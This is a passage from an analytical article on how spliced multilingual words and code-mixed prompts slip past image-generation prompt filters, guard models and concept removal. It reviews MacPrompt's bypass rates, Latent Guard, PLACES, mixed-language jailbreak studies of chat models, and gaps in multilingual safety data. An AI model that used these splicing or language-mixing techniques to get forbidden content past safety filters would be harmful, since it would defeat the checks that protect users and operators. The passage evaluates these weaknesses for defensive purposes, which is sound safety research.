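A filter can't usefully block the short fragments, because they also appear in common, harmless words. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, counted the words in three public collections of real prompts. In one collection, "beautiful" appears in 2,695 of 34,190 prompts. A filter that blocks "eau", three letters of *oiseaux*, would refuse all of those prompts, about 8% of the collection. Blocking "ar", two letters of *pájaros*, would refuse every prompt that contains the word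 "art", which is 27% of the largest collection.

Matching five-letter pieces looks like a fair compromise. It would block few English words and catch all three of Millière's bird words, which contain "jaros", "pajar" and "ajaro". But up to a third of the counted splices would escape, and how many of those still produce birds is unknown. Perhaps few do, since shorter pieces should carry less meaning.

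The compromise also gets worse as the list grows. The table covers four words, but Meta's list has about 54,000. If a typical entry had seven letters, it would contain four fragments of four letters, and the whole list would produce over 200,000 fragments before duplicates are removed. The plain Latin alphabet allows only 456,976 four-letter strings. Many of Meta's languages use other scripts, which reduces the number of Latin fragments, but a list of that size would still catch many ordinary words.

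A narrower rule might block a word only if it contains fragments of two different source words. "Noise" and "success" would pass, since each has a fragment of only one. "Seashell" would still be blocked, because "sea" is in *oiseaux* and "ell" is in *uccelli*. Each word added to the list makes such coincidences more likely.

### Allowing only real words

Millière suggests the more radical defence of rejecting any prompt with a word that isn't in a comprehensive multilingual dictionary. That would stop "uccoisegeljaros" and every other invented word, without anyone having to guess the source words. He concedes that it would also block proper names and typing errors, which would severely limit what people can do with an image model.

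The prompts that Xie and colleagues studied suggest that a strict dictionary check would be severely limiting. The largest collection, DiffusionDB, contains about 2.2 million prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, using 182,386 different terms. One of the most common terms is "artstation", the name of a website where artists show their work, which users add to get a polished style. It appears in 22% of the prompts, and the check would have refused all of those for that word alone.

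A service could add "artstation" to its dictionary, but it couldn't list every person's name. Xie and colleagues found many artists' names in the prompts, including Makoto Shinkai, Katsuhiro Otomo and Victo Ngai. A rule that lets names through needs a way to tell an unfamiliar surname from an invented word.

Dictionaries also lag behind new words, and in some languages they cover even ordinary text poorly. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how lexicographers look for new Korean words in newspapers. A program first compares the text, mainly its nouns, with the headwords of the largest standard dictionary. Over five years it produced 1,627,371 candidates, and the experts accepted 1,269 of them as new words, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the rest were misspellings, incomplete fragments or words the program had analysed wrongly. Korean attaches grammatical particles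 to nouns, so a program has to separate them before it can look the nouns up. A filter that used the same comparison to refuse unknown words would also refuse prompts because of users' misspellings and its own mistakes in analysing words.

The dictionary check also wouldn't replace the keyword list. "Uccelli" is a real Italian word, so it would pass the check, and the service would still need a multilingual list to block it. Even with both, a description such as "a small feathered animal that sings at dawn" would get through.

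### How a trained classifier processes a splice

Developers train a text classifier on labelled prompts, such as "a robin in the snow" (forbidden) and "a squirrel in the snow" (allowed). In the simplest design, it turns a new prompt into an embedding *e* and computes

score = *w* · *e* + *b*

where *w* and *b* are numbers that it learned in training. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the prompt. In effect, the formula draws a boundary through the space of embeddings, with birds on one side and everything else on the other.

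The boundary can work for words missing from the labelled prompts. "Sparrow" falls on the forbidden side because its embedding is close to that of "robin". "Vogel" may too, if the encoder's training text included enough German. German writers use "Vogel" in sentences about nests, wings and eggs, much as English writers use "bird", and an encoder can learn from the similarity. *MacPrompt* notes that plain translations often still trigger filters that compare meanings.

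The tokens in "Uccoisegeljaros" may each be common, but no writer has used them in that order, so the classifier is unlikely to have learned to place the whole word near "bird". Its embedding could easily fall on the allowed side of the boundary.

The word is just as new to the image model, which can still draw a bird from it. One reason may be that its encoder learned from captioned pictures to link the word's fragments with birds, while a classifier trained to separate safe English prompts from unsafe ones has had little chance to learn that link. The encoder's and classifier's tokenizers may also split the word into different fragments.

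The two systems also do different jobs. The generator has to draw something, so even a weak resemblance to "bird" may be enough to produce one, particularly over several tries. A classifier flags a prompt only if its score passes a threshold, which developers set high enough to spare innocent prompts, so the same resemblance could be too weak to trigger it.

### Tests on blended words

Experiments on blends, words that fuse shortened forms of other words, support part of this explanation. *Will it Unblend?* (Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein, 2020) studied BERT, an early Google language model that many text classifiers build on. The researchers collected words that were new to the *New York Times*, including 142 blends such as "shoptics" (shop + optics) and 170 compounds such as "quizmaker", which keep both source words whole.

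One test gave BERT each word's original sentence and a copy with the source words written out separately, then compared the embeddings. Compounds had nearly the same embeddings as their source words, while the embeddings of blends differed greatly from those of their source words.

The researchers tested whether the missing letters were the cause. They used a program to shorten the compounds into artificial blends, turning "junk" and "time" into "junime". The embeddings of these blends moved almost as far from those of their source words as the embeddings of real blends had. Macaronic words lose letters in the same way, and usually lose more.

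When Pinter and colleagues forced BERT to cut "shoptics" at the right places, into sh + op + tics, the gap between blends and compounds stayed nearly the same. A service therefore couldn't expect to solve the problem just by giving its classifier a tokenizer that cuts words at the joins. They didn't test CLIP's encoder, so it is unclear whether an encoder trained on pictures handles missing letters better than BERT does, or only well enough to generate a picture of a bird.

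A guard model built on a recent language model might do better than the older BERT, but recent models still have trouble with a similar task. Millière points out that a person who knows the languages should be able to work out what a macaronic word means, so the letters do contain the information. Lee and colleagues asked nine language models for the source words of 396 Korean blends and abbreviations. Their collection includes "ho-kangseu", a holiday at a hotel near home, from "hotel" and the French "vacance". The team found clear limits in the models' ability to recover the source words, with average scores of around 30 to 50 out of 100 on most of its tasks. Most of the models came out between 2024 and 2026, after many of the words had already appeared in the news.

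That test is harder than a guard model's job in one respect, because a guard model could recognise a bird without naming all the source words. It is easier in two others. The Korean words were in real use, so they might have been in the models' training data, and the instructions told the models to look for source words, which a guard model checking an ordinary prompt is not told to do.

### Comparing a prompt with forbidden concepts

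Latent Guard, a filter that Liu and colleagues designed, compares a prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts on a list, so it matches meanings instead of letters. It uses the image model's own text encoder, so the filter and the generator at least start from the same tokens and embeddings.

To check "a sparrow on a branch" against the concept "bird", the encoder first turns both into embeddings, one for each token. A small trained layer then works out how relevant each token of the prompt is to the concept:

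weights = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)

*Q* comes from the concept, *K* comes from the prompt, and *d* is the length of the lists of numbers being compared. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Here "sparrow" should get a large weight, and "on" and "a" small ones. The layer uses the weights to combine the tokens into a single embedding of the prompt, which is used only for comparison with "bird". The filter calculates the cosine distance between this embedding and the concept's, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and blocks the prompt if the distance is below a threshold. It repeats the comparison for every concept on the list.

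Liu and colleagues trained the layer on prompts about 578 harmful concepts. A language model wrote each prompt and then a safe version of it with the concept taken out. If the concept were "bird", the pair could be "a bird on a branch" and "a squirrel on a branch". Training moves the first prompt towards "bird" and the second away from it, so the layer learns to ignore the branch.

The team then tested the filter on 145 concepts that it had not used in training. In one test, the prompts named the concept. In another, they used a synonym. In a third, they contained nonsense text that a program had tuned until the encoder gave the prompt almost the same embedding as the original. These are the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that each method sorted correctly:

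| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Tuned nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP embeddings compared directly | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model asked to judge the prompt | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Comparing CLIP embeddings without the trained layer works badly, probably because the rest of the prompt outweighs the one word that matters. With the layer, accuracy hardly depends on the wording. The filter still needs a good list of concepts. On a separate collection of prompts, its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 54.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts. But operators can add a concept without retraining the filter, so if they had left out penguins, they could add them immediately.

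The last column comes closest to macaronic prompts, since the text is meaningless to a reader but the encoder still gives it a meaningful embedding. Latent Guard's result there is encouraging, and it should catch a splice fairly easily if the splice's embedding is very close to that of "bird". But the tuned nonsense imitated the embedding of the original prompt, which is what Latent Guard examines. A splice only has to produce a picture of a bird, and its embedding may be some way from that of "bird" when it does. Sharing an encoder reduces the mismatch between Latent Guard and the generator but doesn't remove it, because the generator learned to turn embeddings into pictures from an enormous number of images, while Latent Guard's layer learned its comparison from a much smaller set of written prompts.

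Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the distance from "bird" is 0.2 for "sparrow", 0.4 for "Vogel" and 0.6 for "uccoisegeljaros" (these numbers are invented). The filter blocks the first two words and passes the splice. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would block the splice, but might also block "nest", "feather" and "aeroplane". The service could instead treat any word its classifier can't classify as unsafe, but like the dictionary check, this would refuse many of the same names and typing errors.

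## How often do mixed-language prompts get through in tests?

Millière gave no success rates for his spliced words, but *MacPrompt*, a study by researchers at Wuhan and Tianjin universities, reports them for its own. The team ran its prompts through three prompt filters and counted how many each accepted. It also ran them on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with and without concept removal, and counted how many produced the forbidden content in the first picture and how many did so in at least one of five.

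The prompts covered sexual content and violence, which real services restrict, and four harmless objects that the team treated as banned: dogs, cats, cars and birds. The bird prompts are about as close as a real test comes to the imaginary service that bans pictures of birds.

### Getting past the prompt filter

The study reports filter results for the sexual and violent prompts only. Besides a keyword list, the team tested Latent Guard and a text classifier built on BERT. For comparison, it put six earlier attack methods, none of which relies on spliced words, through the same filters. These are the pass rates:

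| Prompt filter | Subject | Spliced words | Six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Sexual content | 100% | 52% to 100% |
| Keyword list | Violence | 100% | 48% to 92% |
| Latent Guard | Sexual content | 82% | 56% to 98% |
| Latent Guard | Violence | 80% | 56% to 92% |
| BERT classifier | Sexual content | 70% | 36% to 94% |
| BERT classifier | Violence | 98% | 54% to 94% |

The keyword list stopped none of the spliced prompts, as expected, and Latent Guard caught only 18% to 20% of them. Latent Guard did much better in its developers' own test on nonsense tuned to imitate a plain prompt's embedding, where its accuracy was 81.9%. If half of the prompts in that test were unsafe, it caught at least 64% of the unsafe ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and different forbidden concepts, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising, since a spliced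 word doesn't have to imitate a plain prompt's embedding.

The BERT classifier stopped 30% of the spliced prompts about sexual content and 2% of those about violence. It also accepted at least 90% of the violent prompts from four of the other six methods, so it probably isn't very good at recognising violence. That weakness may explain more than the splicing does about why 98% of the violent spliced prompts got through.

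Spliced words got past the keyword list 100% of the time, but most of the other methods also did well against it. Five of the six got between 92% and 100% of their sexual prompts through, and between 76% and 92% of their violent ones. On sexual content, four of the six did better than spliced words against the BERT classifier, and four did better against Latent Guard. These filters are weak against disguised prompts in general, and mixing languages inside a word is one of several disguises that work.

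### Getting the forbidden picture

Spliced words had a clearer advantage over other methods in the pictures they produced. Without concept removal, 56% of the spliced prompts for sexual content produced it in the first picture, and 96% did so within five. The best of the other methods reached 30% and 52%. The other methods seem to have lost the prompt's subject more often while disguising it.

For violent images, however, one rival method did better than spliced prompts. Spliced prompts produced violence in the first picture 42% of the time and within five pictures 72% of the time, compared with 60% and 85% for the rival method.

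An attacker needs a prompt that both gets past the filter and produces the forbidden picture, but the study reports these two results separately. The BERT classifier accepted 70% of the spliced prompts for sexual content, and 96% of such prompts produced the forbidden picture within five tries. If both figures describe the same set of prompts, then between 66% and 70% of them did both. If only the first picture counts, the range is 26% to 56%. The true figure depends on whether the prompts that got past the classifier were also the ones that worked best on the image model.

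Success rates were higher for harmless objects. The table gives the share of spliced prompts that produced the object in the first picture, then the share that produced it in at least one of the first five. ESD, FMN and EAP are methods of concept removal.

| Object | No concept removal | ESD | FMN | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 78% / 98% | 46% / 88% |
| Car | 92% / 100% | 50% / 94% | 86% / 98% | 60% / 96% |
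| Cat | 86% / 98% | 32% / 74% | 74% / 98% | 44% / 80% |
| Bird | 70% / 94% | 44% / 78% | 64% / 84% | 58% / 80% |

On an undefended model, a spliced prompt for a bird usually produces a bird. The team used 200 prompts for the four objects. If it divided them evenly, each percentage is based on 50 prompts, and the true rate for birds could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. The difference between birds and dogs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between cats and cars could easily be.

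The two bird figures also indicate that some prompts worked nearly every time and others hardly at all. If every prompt had a 70% chance of producing a bird on each try, 99.8% of them would have produced at least one in five tries, but only 94% did. Millière's splices varied in a similar way, giving butterflies in one spelling and mushrooms in another.

All these rates are for words the team had already chosen because they worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Someone who joined pieces of dictionary words by hand and tried the result once would probably succeed less often.

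### What concept removal changed

ESD is meant to stop a model from drawing a chosen object at all. After ESD, spliced prompts still produced the object in the first picture between 32% of the time (cats) and 64% (dogs). With five tries, the range was 74% to 94%.

It is less clear how much the splicing contributed, because the study gives no figures for the original prompts. If "a cat" still produced a cat in 30% of first pictures after ESD, the 32% for spliced prompts would mean that splicing added almost nothing, but if "a cat" never produced one, the 32% would show a serious weakness in the defence.

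The team compared its object prompts with those of MMP-Attack, an earlier method designed for objects. Without concept removal, spliced words did better for all four objects. Against the three removal methods, MMP-Attack had the higher first-picture rate in seven of 12 comparisons, spliced words had the higher rate in four, and they tied in one. Spliced words therefore have no special advantage against concept removal. The results fit the argument that concept removal targets a single text embedding and leaves other ways to produce the same picture.

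The study tested nine defences of this kind on sexual and violent prompts, counting three strengths of one method, SLD, as separate defences, and results varied widely. At its strongest setting, SLD cut the success rate on the first picture from 42% to 8% for violent prompts, but only from 56% to 52% for sexual ones. PromptGuard held the success rate for sexual prompts to 24% on the first picture and 34% within five pictures, the lowest five-picture rate for sexual content.

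The abstract emphasises the upper end, with success rates of 92% for sexual content and 90% for violence. The 90% comes from SafeGen, which its paper describes as a defence against sexually explicit pictures, so it's unsurprising that it lets violence through. The other eight defences held five-picture success for violence to between 34% and 74%.

### How similar the prompts look to a model

The researchers also compared the prompts' CLIP embeddings and found that, for all six subjects, the spliced prompts were closer to a safe prompt than to the original forbidden one. For dogs, the similarity was 0.951 to the safe prompt and 0.922 to the original. For birds, the two were nearly equal, at 0.896 and 0.895.

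Pictures from the spliced and original prompts had similarities between 0.73 and 0.86. This supports the explanation that filters miss the word because the text measures as not very close to "dog", even though the picture plainly shows one. The numbers are hard to interpret on their own, though, because prompts that share most of their words have similar embeddings anyway, and the differences are only a few hundredths.

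The similarity scores also don't predict success very well. Pictures from the spliced car prompts were the least similar to those from the original prompts, at 0.73, yet these prompts succeeded 92% of the time on the first try. Bird pictures were slightly more similar, at 0.74, and the bird prompts succeeded 70% of the time. Two pictures can look quite different and still both show a car.

### What the success rates leave out

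The tests used three image classifiers, one for sexual content, one for violence and one for the four objects, to determine whether each picture counted as a success. Such classifiers make mistakes, so they might count a vaguely doglike shape as a dog or miss a strange-looking bird.

Every picture that counted as a success was one that a classifier recognised, so a service using the same classifier as an output filter, at the same threshold, would have blocked all of them. The main results include no output filter, so they show how well spliced words work against a prompt filter or concept removal alone, which is less protection than a careful service would have.

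Commercial services would be a more realistic test, since users receive only the pictures that pass every check. The study reports that spliced prompts succeeded 65% of the time on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and 96% of the time on Doubao, ByteDance's assistant. It gives both figures in a single sentence, without the number of prompts, the number of tries or the mix of subjects.

If those rates are right, the services' checks did very little. OpenAI reported a figure of only about 1% for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but that is a later product, and OpenAI did not say whether its test included macaronic words. These numbers therefore don't show how often spliced words would get past the checks on a current service.

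### Everyday code-mixing

Millions of people mix languages without trying to fool anyone, and *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence about how filters treat their prompts. It describes a project by Google DeepMind and universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Students typed prompts and received 12 pictures at a time from a set of image models that included versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They submitted any picture they considered harmful and explained why. The resulting collection, PLACES, holds 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

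The organisers let the students write in any language. One prompt was for "some group of dabbobi" on a ranch in Kano State, Nigeria. "Dabbobi" is Hausa for "animals", and the rest of the sentence is English, as in "a pájaro on a branch".

Rastogi and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the non-English parts of the mixed prompts into English. They then ran both versions through two text filters from Google, the guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. If mixing languages hides meaning from a filter, the filter should flag the English version more often.

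The paper doesn't state how many prompts went into this comparison, but it says that 20% of the prompts in the collection mix languages within a sentence. The collection has about 20,550 different prompts, so the comparison probably covers roughly 4,100.

A program identified the languages, and its labels look unreliable. It listed Japanese among the most common languages in the collection, and it found mixing in 42.2% of the prompts in an earlier online collection, even though more than half of that collection's contributors were probably North American. Some of the 4,100 prompts may be English prompts that contain a local name. Translation would barely change those, which would make the filters appear more consistent than they are.

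These are the results as percentages of the mixed prompts, with totals added:

| Filter's decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged the English, passed the mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Passed the English, flagged the mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| **Total flagged in English** | **5.46%** | **20.93%** |
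| **Total flagged when mixed** | **4.90%** | **20.63%** |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the second row. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, but 39% of those (2.13% of all prompts) got through when mixed. For Perspective API, the share was about 25%. They conclude that mixed prompts can get around filters that would catch their English counterparts.

The third row complicates that conclusion. Of the prompts that each filter flagged when mixed, ShieldGemma passed 32% in English and Perspective API passed 24%. The same table could therefore be used to claim that translating prompts into English gets about a third of flagged prompts past ShieldGemma. Overall, mixing lowered the share of prompts flagged by 0.56 percentage points for ShieldGemma and 0.30 for Perspective API.

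Differences this small could be due to chance. If there were 4,100 prompts, about 87 got past ShieldGemma only when mixed and about 64 only in English. If mixing languages were as likely to get a prompt blocked as to get it through, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. For Perspective API, the counts would be about 216 and 204, and a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 60% of the time. ShieldGemma may be slightly more lenient towards mixed prompts, but there is no sign that Perspective API is.

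### Evasion or inconsistency?

Most of the changes look like inconsistency. The filters often flag one version of a request and pass the other, and neither version reliably gets through more often. In one example from the paper, a filter flagged "Generate an image of a man holding igiya" but passed the same prompt with "rope" in place of the Hausa word "igiya". The original was not an attempt at evasion, and a user who typed it could have had a harmless request refused.

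In *A Two-Way Street*, a survey of research on code-mixing, Mazumder and Anil (2026) report that large language models lose accuracy on mixed text across 18 languages, and that the performance of embedding models drops by up to 27% across 11 tasks that involve switching between languages. A filter with the same weakness should miss more unsafe mixed-language prompts and flag more innocent ones.

Inconsistency still helps an attacker, who can respond to a blocked prompt by trying the other version, whether English or mixed. In this test, ShieldGemma would have stopped someone who tried both versions on only 3.33% of the prompts, compared with 5.46% for someone who used English alone. With Perspective API, the share would have fallen from 20.93% to 15.66%. A filter can therefore be easier to get past with repeated attempts even when its overall flagging rate hardly changes.

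It's less certain that mixing languages creates this weakness. ShieldGemma scores each prompt and counts it as harmful above 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.52 in English might drop to 0.48 after almost any change of wording, including swapping one English word for another. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers would have needed a third version of each prompt, reworded in English. The 39% for mixed prompts would be unremarkable if 35% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged had also passed after an English rewording, but mixing would be a real problem if only 5% had.

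The students judged the pictures, but nobody in the comparison judged whether a filter should have blocked the text. When ShieldGemma flags a prompt in English but passes the mixed version, the flag may therefore have been the mistake.

This is especially likely here because the collection's organisers steered students towards innocently worded prompts that produced harmful pictures. Such prompts contain little for a text filter to flag, which helps explain why ShieldGemma passed about 93% in both versions. But ShieldGemma didn't flag any prompt for violence in either version, although some students had reported violent pictures, so it may have been too lenient with English prompts to begin with.

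Machine translation adds another uncertainty. Google Translate may choose a stronger or weaker word than the student intended, or mistranslate a word that has a special meaning in Kano or Mangalore. The two prompts being compared then have different meanings. Even a correct translation can change a word's associations. In the paper's example of a prompt that passed only when mixed, the translation replaced "masjid" with "mosque". Both words name the same building, but they probably appear in different contexts in the training data of a filter trained mainly on English.

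The test also provides little evidence about spliced words, because "dabbobi" and "igiya" are real Hausa words that a filter could have learned from ordinary text. The near balance in PLACES therefore doesn't contradict the high pass rates in *MacPrompt*, where the team deliberately looked for disguises.

### When the image model misunderstands

Students in the PLACES project also found many prompts that produced the wrong picture. Participants from Punjab asked for local dishes such as "vada pav" and got burgers and chips. When students in Ghana asked for "an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning one from the Ewe people, a model drew a white man operating on a sheep. It had evidently read "Ewe" as the English word for a female sheep.

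Students in Nigeria and Ghana found that the models also had trouble with scientific names, often producing unrelated objects for *Zea mays* (maize) and *Sitophilus oryzae* (the rice weevil). The explanation for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" relies on a model linking pieces of Latin family names with birds, and these failures suggest that a model may have learned that link for some names and not for others.

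These failures can't give a success rate because the collection contains only the pictures that students chose to report. It leaves out the ordinary pictures of maize and the mixed prompts that worked as intended. The failures show why an attacker can't just choose the most obscure language, since the image model may not recognize the word either and could produce the wrong picture, such as a sheep.

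### Chat models

Chat models have been studied more, and the reported effects vary greatly. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, conclude from earlier studies that models often comply with mixed-language requests they would refuse in English. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, report that a 2025 experiment by Yoo, Yang and Lee found 46.7% more successful attacks with mixed prompts than with English ones. In their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues translated separate parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish. Which part they translated changed refusal rates by at most 5.3 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek and by less than 2 on GPT-5.4-mini, but by 13.7 points for Spanish on Mistral Small 4. Only the Mistral difference remained statistically significant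 after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Chinese and Spanish both have plenty of training text, so the effect could differ in languages with less, such as Hausa or Kannada.

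## Why is it hard for a safety classifier to cover many languages?

Most of the labelled examples used to train text classifiers are in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by Astroware AI on its own guard model, reports that in early tests, harmful prompts got past the model far more often after translation than in English. The report's explanation is that the underlying language model could process the other languages but had never been trained on harmful examples in them.

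Even widely spoken languages have few examples. About 250 million people speak Bangla, but *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) found only 10,245 prompts after combining the Bangla parts of six public collections. Of these, 2,881 were customer complaints, added because safety collections contain so few harmless requests. Most of the rest came from English originals. By comparison, HaloGuard 1.0 has about 470,000 prompts in English alone.

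High English scores can hide a safety classifier's weakness in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages and cultures, found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English. The highest English score was 98.56 out of 100, but the benchmark's developers warn that such results don't carry over to languages with less training text.

### Translated training data

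Developers usually fill the gap with machine translation, which is cheap but adds errors. For HaloGuard 1.0, Astroware AI used language models instead of human translators to translate prompts into 46 languages, and some of the models refused to translate harmful ones. One model returned a refusal in Swahili instead of a translation. The company's English-language check for refusals missed it, so it entered the training data labelled harmless. Another model got stuck repeating itself in more than 27% of its Yoruba output.

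Translating only the harmful training prompts can also mislead a classifier. An early version of HaloGuard 1.0 was trained this way. It learned that text in a non-Latin script was probably unsafe, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The company fixed this by translating the harmless prompts too. The bird-forbidding service would similarly refuse a Hindi prompt for a squirrel if its classifier's only Hindi training prompts were about birds.

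Test sets also contain translation errors. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a widely used collection of harmful requests in ten languages. The raters found noticeable translation problems in about 11% of them. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A classifier that correctly allows the mistranslated request is still marked as failing.

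### Words cut into many pieces

When a tokenizer is built mostly from English text, most of its joins are for English words. The small tokenizer described earlier keeps "bird" whole but cuts the Hausa word for it, "tsuntsu", into seven letters. A classifier then has to work out the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in hundreds of unrelated words. Gupta and colleagues report that tokenizers often break words in scripts such as those used for Hindi and Arabic into meaningless fragments.

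The Latin alphabet doesn't always prevent this. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested a classifier on 11 languages absent from its safety training. It scored 86.1 in Galician but 82.6 in Icelandic. They think it did worse in Icelandic because Icelandic words take many forms, which the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. The scores fit that explanation but can't confirm it, since the two languages differ in many other ways.

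Gupta and colleagues review earlier proposals to rewrite non-Latin text in Latin letters so that it shares more tokens with English. This can help a language model with some tasks, but it also produces spellings that may not have been in a safety classifier's training data. Kabir and colleagues found that two multilingual guard models missed about twice as many unsafe Bangla prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script.

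### The same letters, another meaning

The German word "Gift" means poison. A filter trained on English may allow a German request for poison because the word looks like the English for a present, while a keyword list that includes the German word will block English prompts about a birthday gift. In Danish, "and" means duck, so if the bird-forbidding service added that word to an international list, it would block a large share of all English prompts. In Swahili, "ndege" means both bird and aeroplane, so even a filter trained on Swahili needs the rest of the sentence to distinguish the two meanings.

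In a sentence written in one language, the surrounding words usually show which meaning of a word applies, but they help less in a code-mixed sentence. "A Gift on a table" could be English with a stray capital letter, or it could contain the German noun "Gift", which means poison. Image models also confuse words that are spelled alike. One drew a sheep for a prompt about a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people.

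### Harms that depend on the place

Translating a classifier's training examples into another language doesn't adapt them to the rules of the countries where that language is spoken. For example, one country might forbid pictures of eagles because an eagle is on its coat of arms, but allow pictures of all other birds. A classifier trained on another country's rules would make mistakes there even if it understood every word.

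In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from such rules. They extracted the rules, in the original languages, from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, and had language models write prompts that broke or respected each one. They then rewrote the prompts to include local institutions and professional language. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, caught 67% of the plainly worded violations and 21% of the rewritten ones. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, caught 44% and 4% respectively.

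It isn't clear how much of that drop comes from local norms, since the rewriting also hid the violation in bureaucratic wording that might get past a filter in any language. One comparison suggests that giving a model the relevant rule matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the rule along with each prompt, still caught 72% of the rewritten violations. But it is a larger model, and it wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless prompts in the plainly worded set.

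Kabir and colleagues include 108 Bangla prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Six chat models responded appropriately to 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 68.4% to 83.3% for each of the other sources. The models also gave the right severity label to only 9.0% of them, lower than for any other source. This second result is weaker evidence about local harms, because 88 of the 108 prompts belong to the most severe category, and the models recognised only 12.3% of prompts in that category across all sources.

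### One threshold for every language

If a classifier's scores run lower or higher in one language than in English, the same blocking threshold has a different effect there.

Suppose that harmless English prompts score 0.30 on average and prompts about birds score 0.70, with scores in each group spread normally around the average with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 blocks 2.3% of the harmless prompts and misses 2.3% of the bird prompts. Now suppose that every Hausa score is 0.15 lower. The classifier separates the two groups just as well, but a threshold of 0.50 misses 31% of the Hausa bird prompts. Lowering it to 0.35 would fix Hausa and block 31% of harmless English prompts. (These numbers are invented.)

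Separate thresholds would solve that problem. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) defines them for detectors that look for a hidden statistical mark in AI-written text. Adapted to a prompt filter, the definition is:

threshold for a language = the score that only a share α of its harmless prompts exceed

With α at 1%, the service would accept one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts in each language. The audit compares this with a single threshold set on text from all the languages together, as a stand-in for the one a deployed detector would use.

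Many guard models output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a score that an operator can adjust. *TWGuard* (2026) points out that this amounts to a fixed threshold. An operator can recover a score from the probability the model gives to its first output word, but has to do so deliberately.

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", that an operator can count as safe or unsafe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a competing guard model, found that counting controversial prompts as unsafe raised the largest Qwen3Guard model's score by 2.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the language.

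### Which language is it?

A filter can apply a separate threshold, word list or classifier for each language only if it can identify the prompt's language. Programs can usually identify the language of a full sentence, but *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports that they do badly on single words. GlotLID, a widely used program, gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for sentences and only 0.31 for words. It identified "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

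Image prompts are often short, which makes their language hard to identify, and mixed prompts are harder still. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) tested several language-identification programs on text that combined two languages, and most scored close to zero when they had to name both. They scored around 48 to 50 when one correct language was enough, often by naming a dominant language such as English. For "a pájaro on a branch", such a program would report English, and the service would send the prompt to its English filter, the one least likely to recognize "pájaro".

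Newer language identification programs are much better. *MixLID* (2026) describes one that can label the individual parts of a text. Its accuracy on a benchmark of code-mixed text was 77.4% after the first of two training stages and 94.5% after both, so ordinary code-mixing may soon stop being a serious obstacle. Macaronic words are a different problem, because a word such as "uccoisegeljaros" has no correct language label.

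### How mixing multiplies the task

A service that wants to support 100 languages needs examples in 100 languages. If people also mix them, the number of combinations is much larger:

| Languages in one prompt | Combinations from 100 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 |
| 3 | 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |

HaloGuard 1.0 has about 1.26 million prompts. Spread evenly over 4,950 language pairs, they would give about 254 per pair, and speakers can mix each pair in many ways. Either language can supply the grammar, and speakers can write Hindi or Bangla words in their native script or in Latin letters.

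A classifier may not need examples of every pair of languages, though, because one that has learned both languages may handle much of the mixture without special training. When Kabir and colleagues replaced some of the words in Bangla prompts with words from another language, six chat models became slightly worse at judging severity, and the drop was similar for English (2.6 points), Hindi (2.2) and Urdu (1.8). Mazumder and Anil cite a study of hate speech in mixed Hindi and English in which a model trained only on separate Hindi and English examples scored 0.60 out of 1. Adding mixed examples raised the score to 0.63.

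Safety classifiers probably fail on the language pairs that nobody tests. Hindi mixed with English is among the best-covered combinations, and a good result on it is little evidence that a classifier can handle Hausa mixed with French. Combinations of four languages, such as "uccoisegeljaros", hardly occur in everyday writing, so developers have little reason to collect them.

### Separating the language from the prompt

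When a model fails on a Swahili prompt, the cause could be a weak model, a hard request, the Swahili language or something about that request in Swahili. An average failure rate mixes all four. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate these causes using item response theory, which examiners use to tell whether a pupil failed because of low ability or a hard question.

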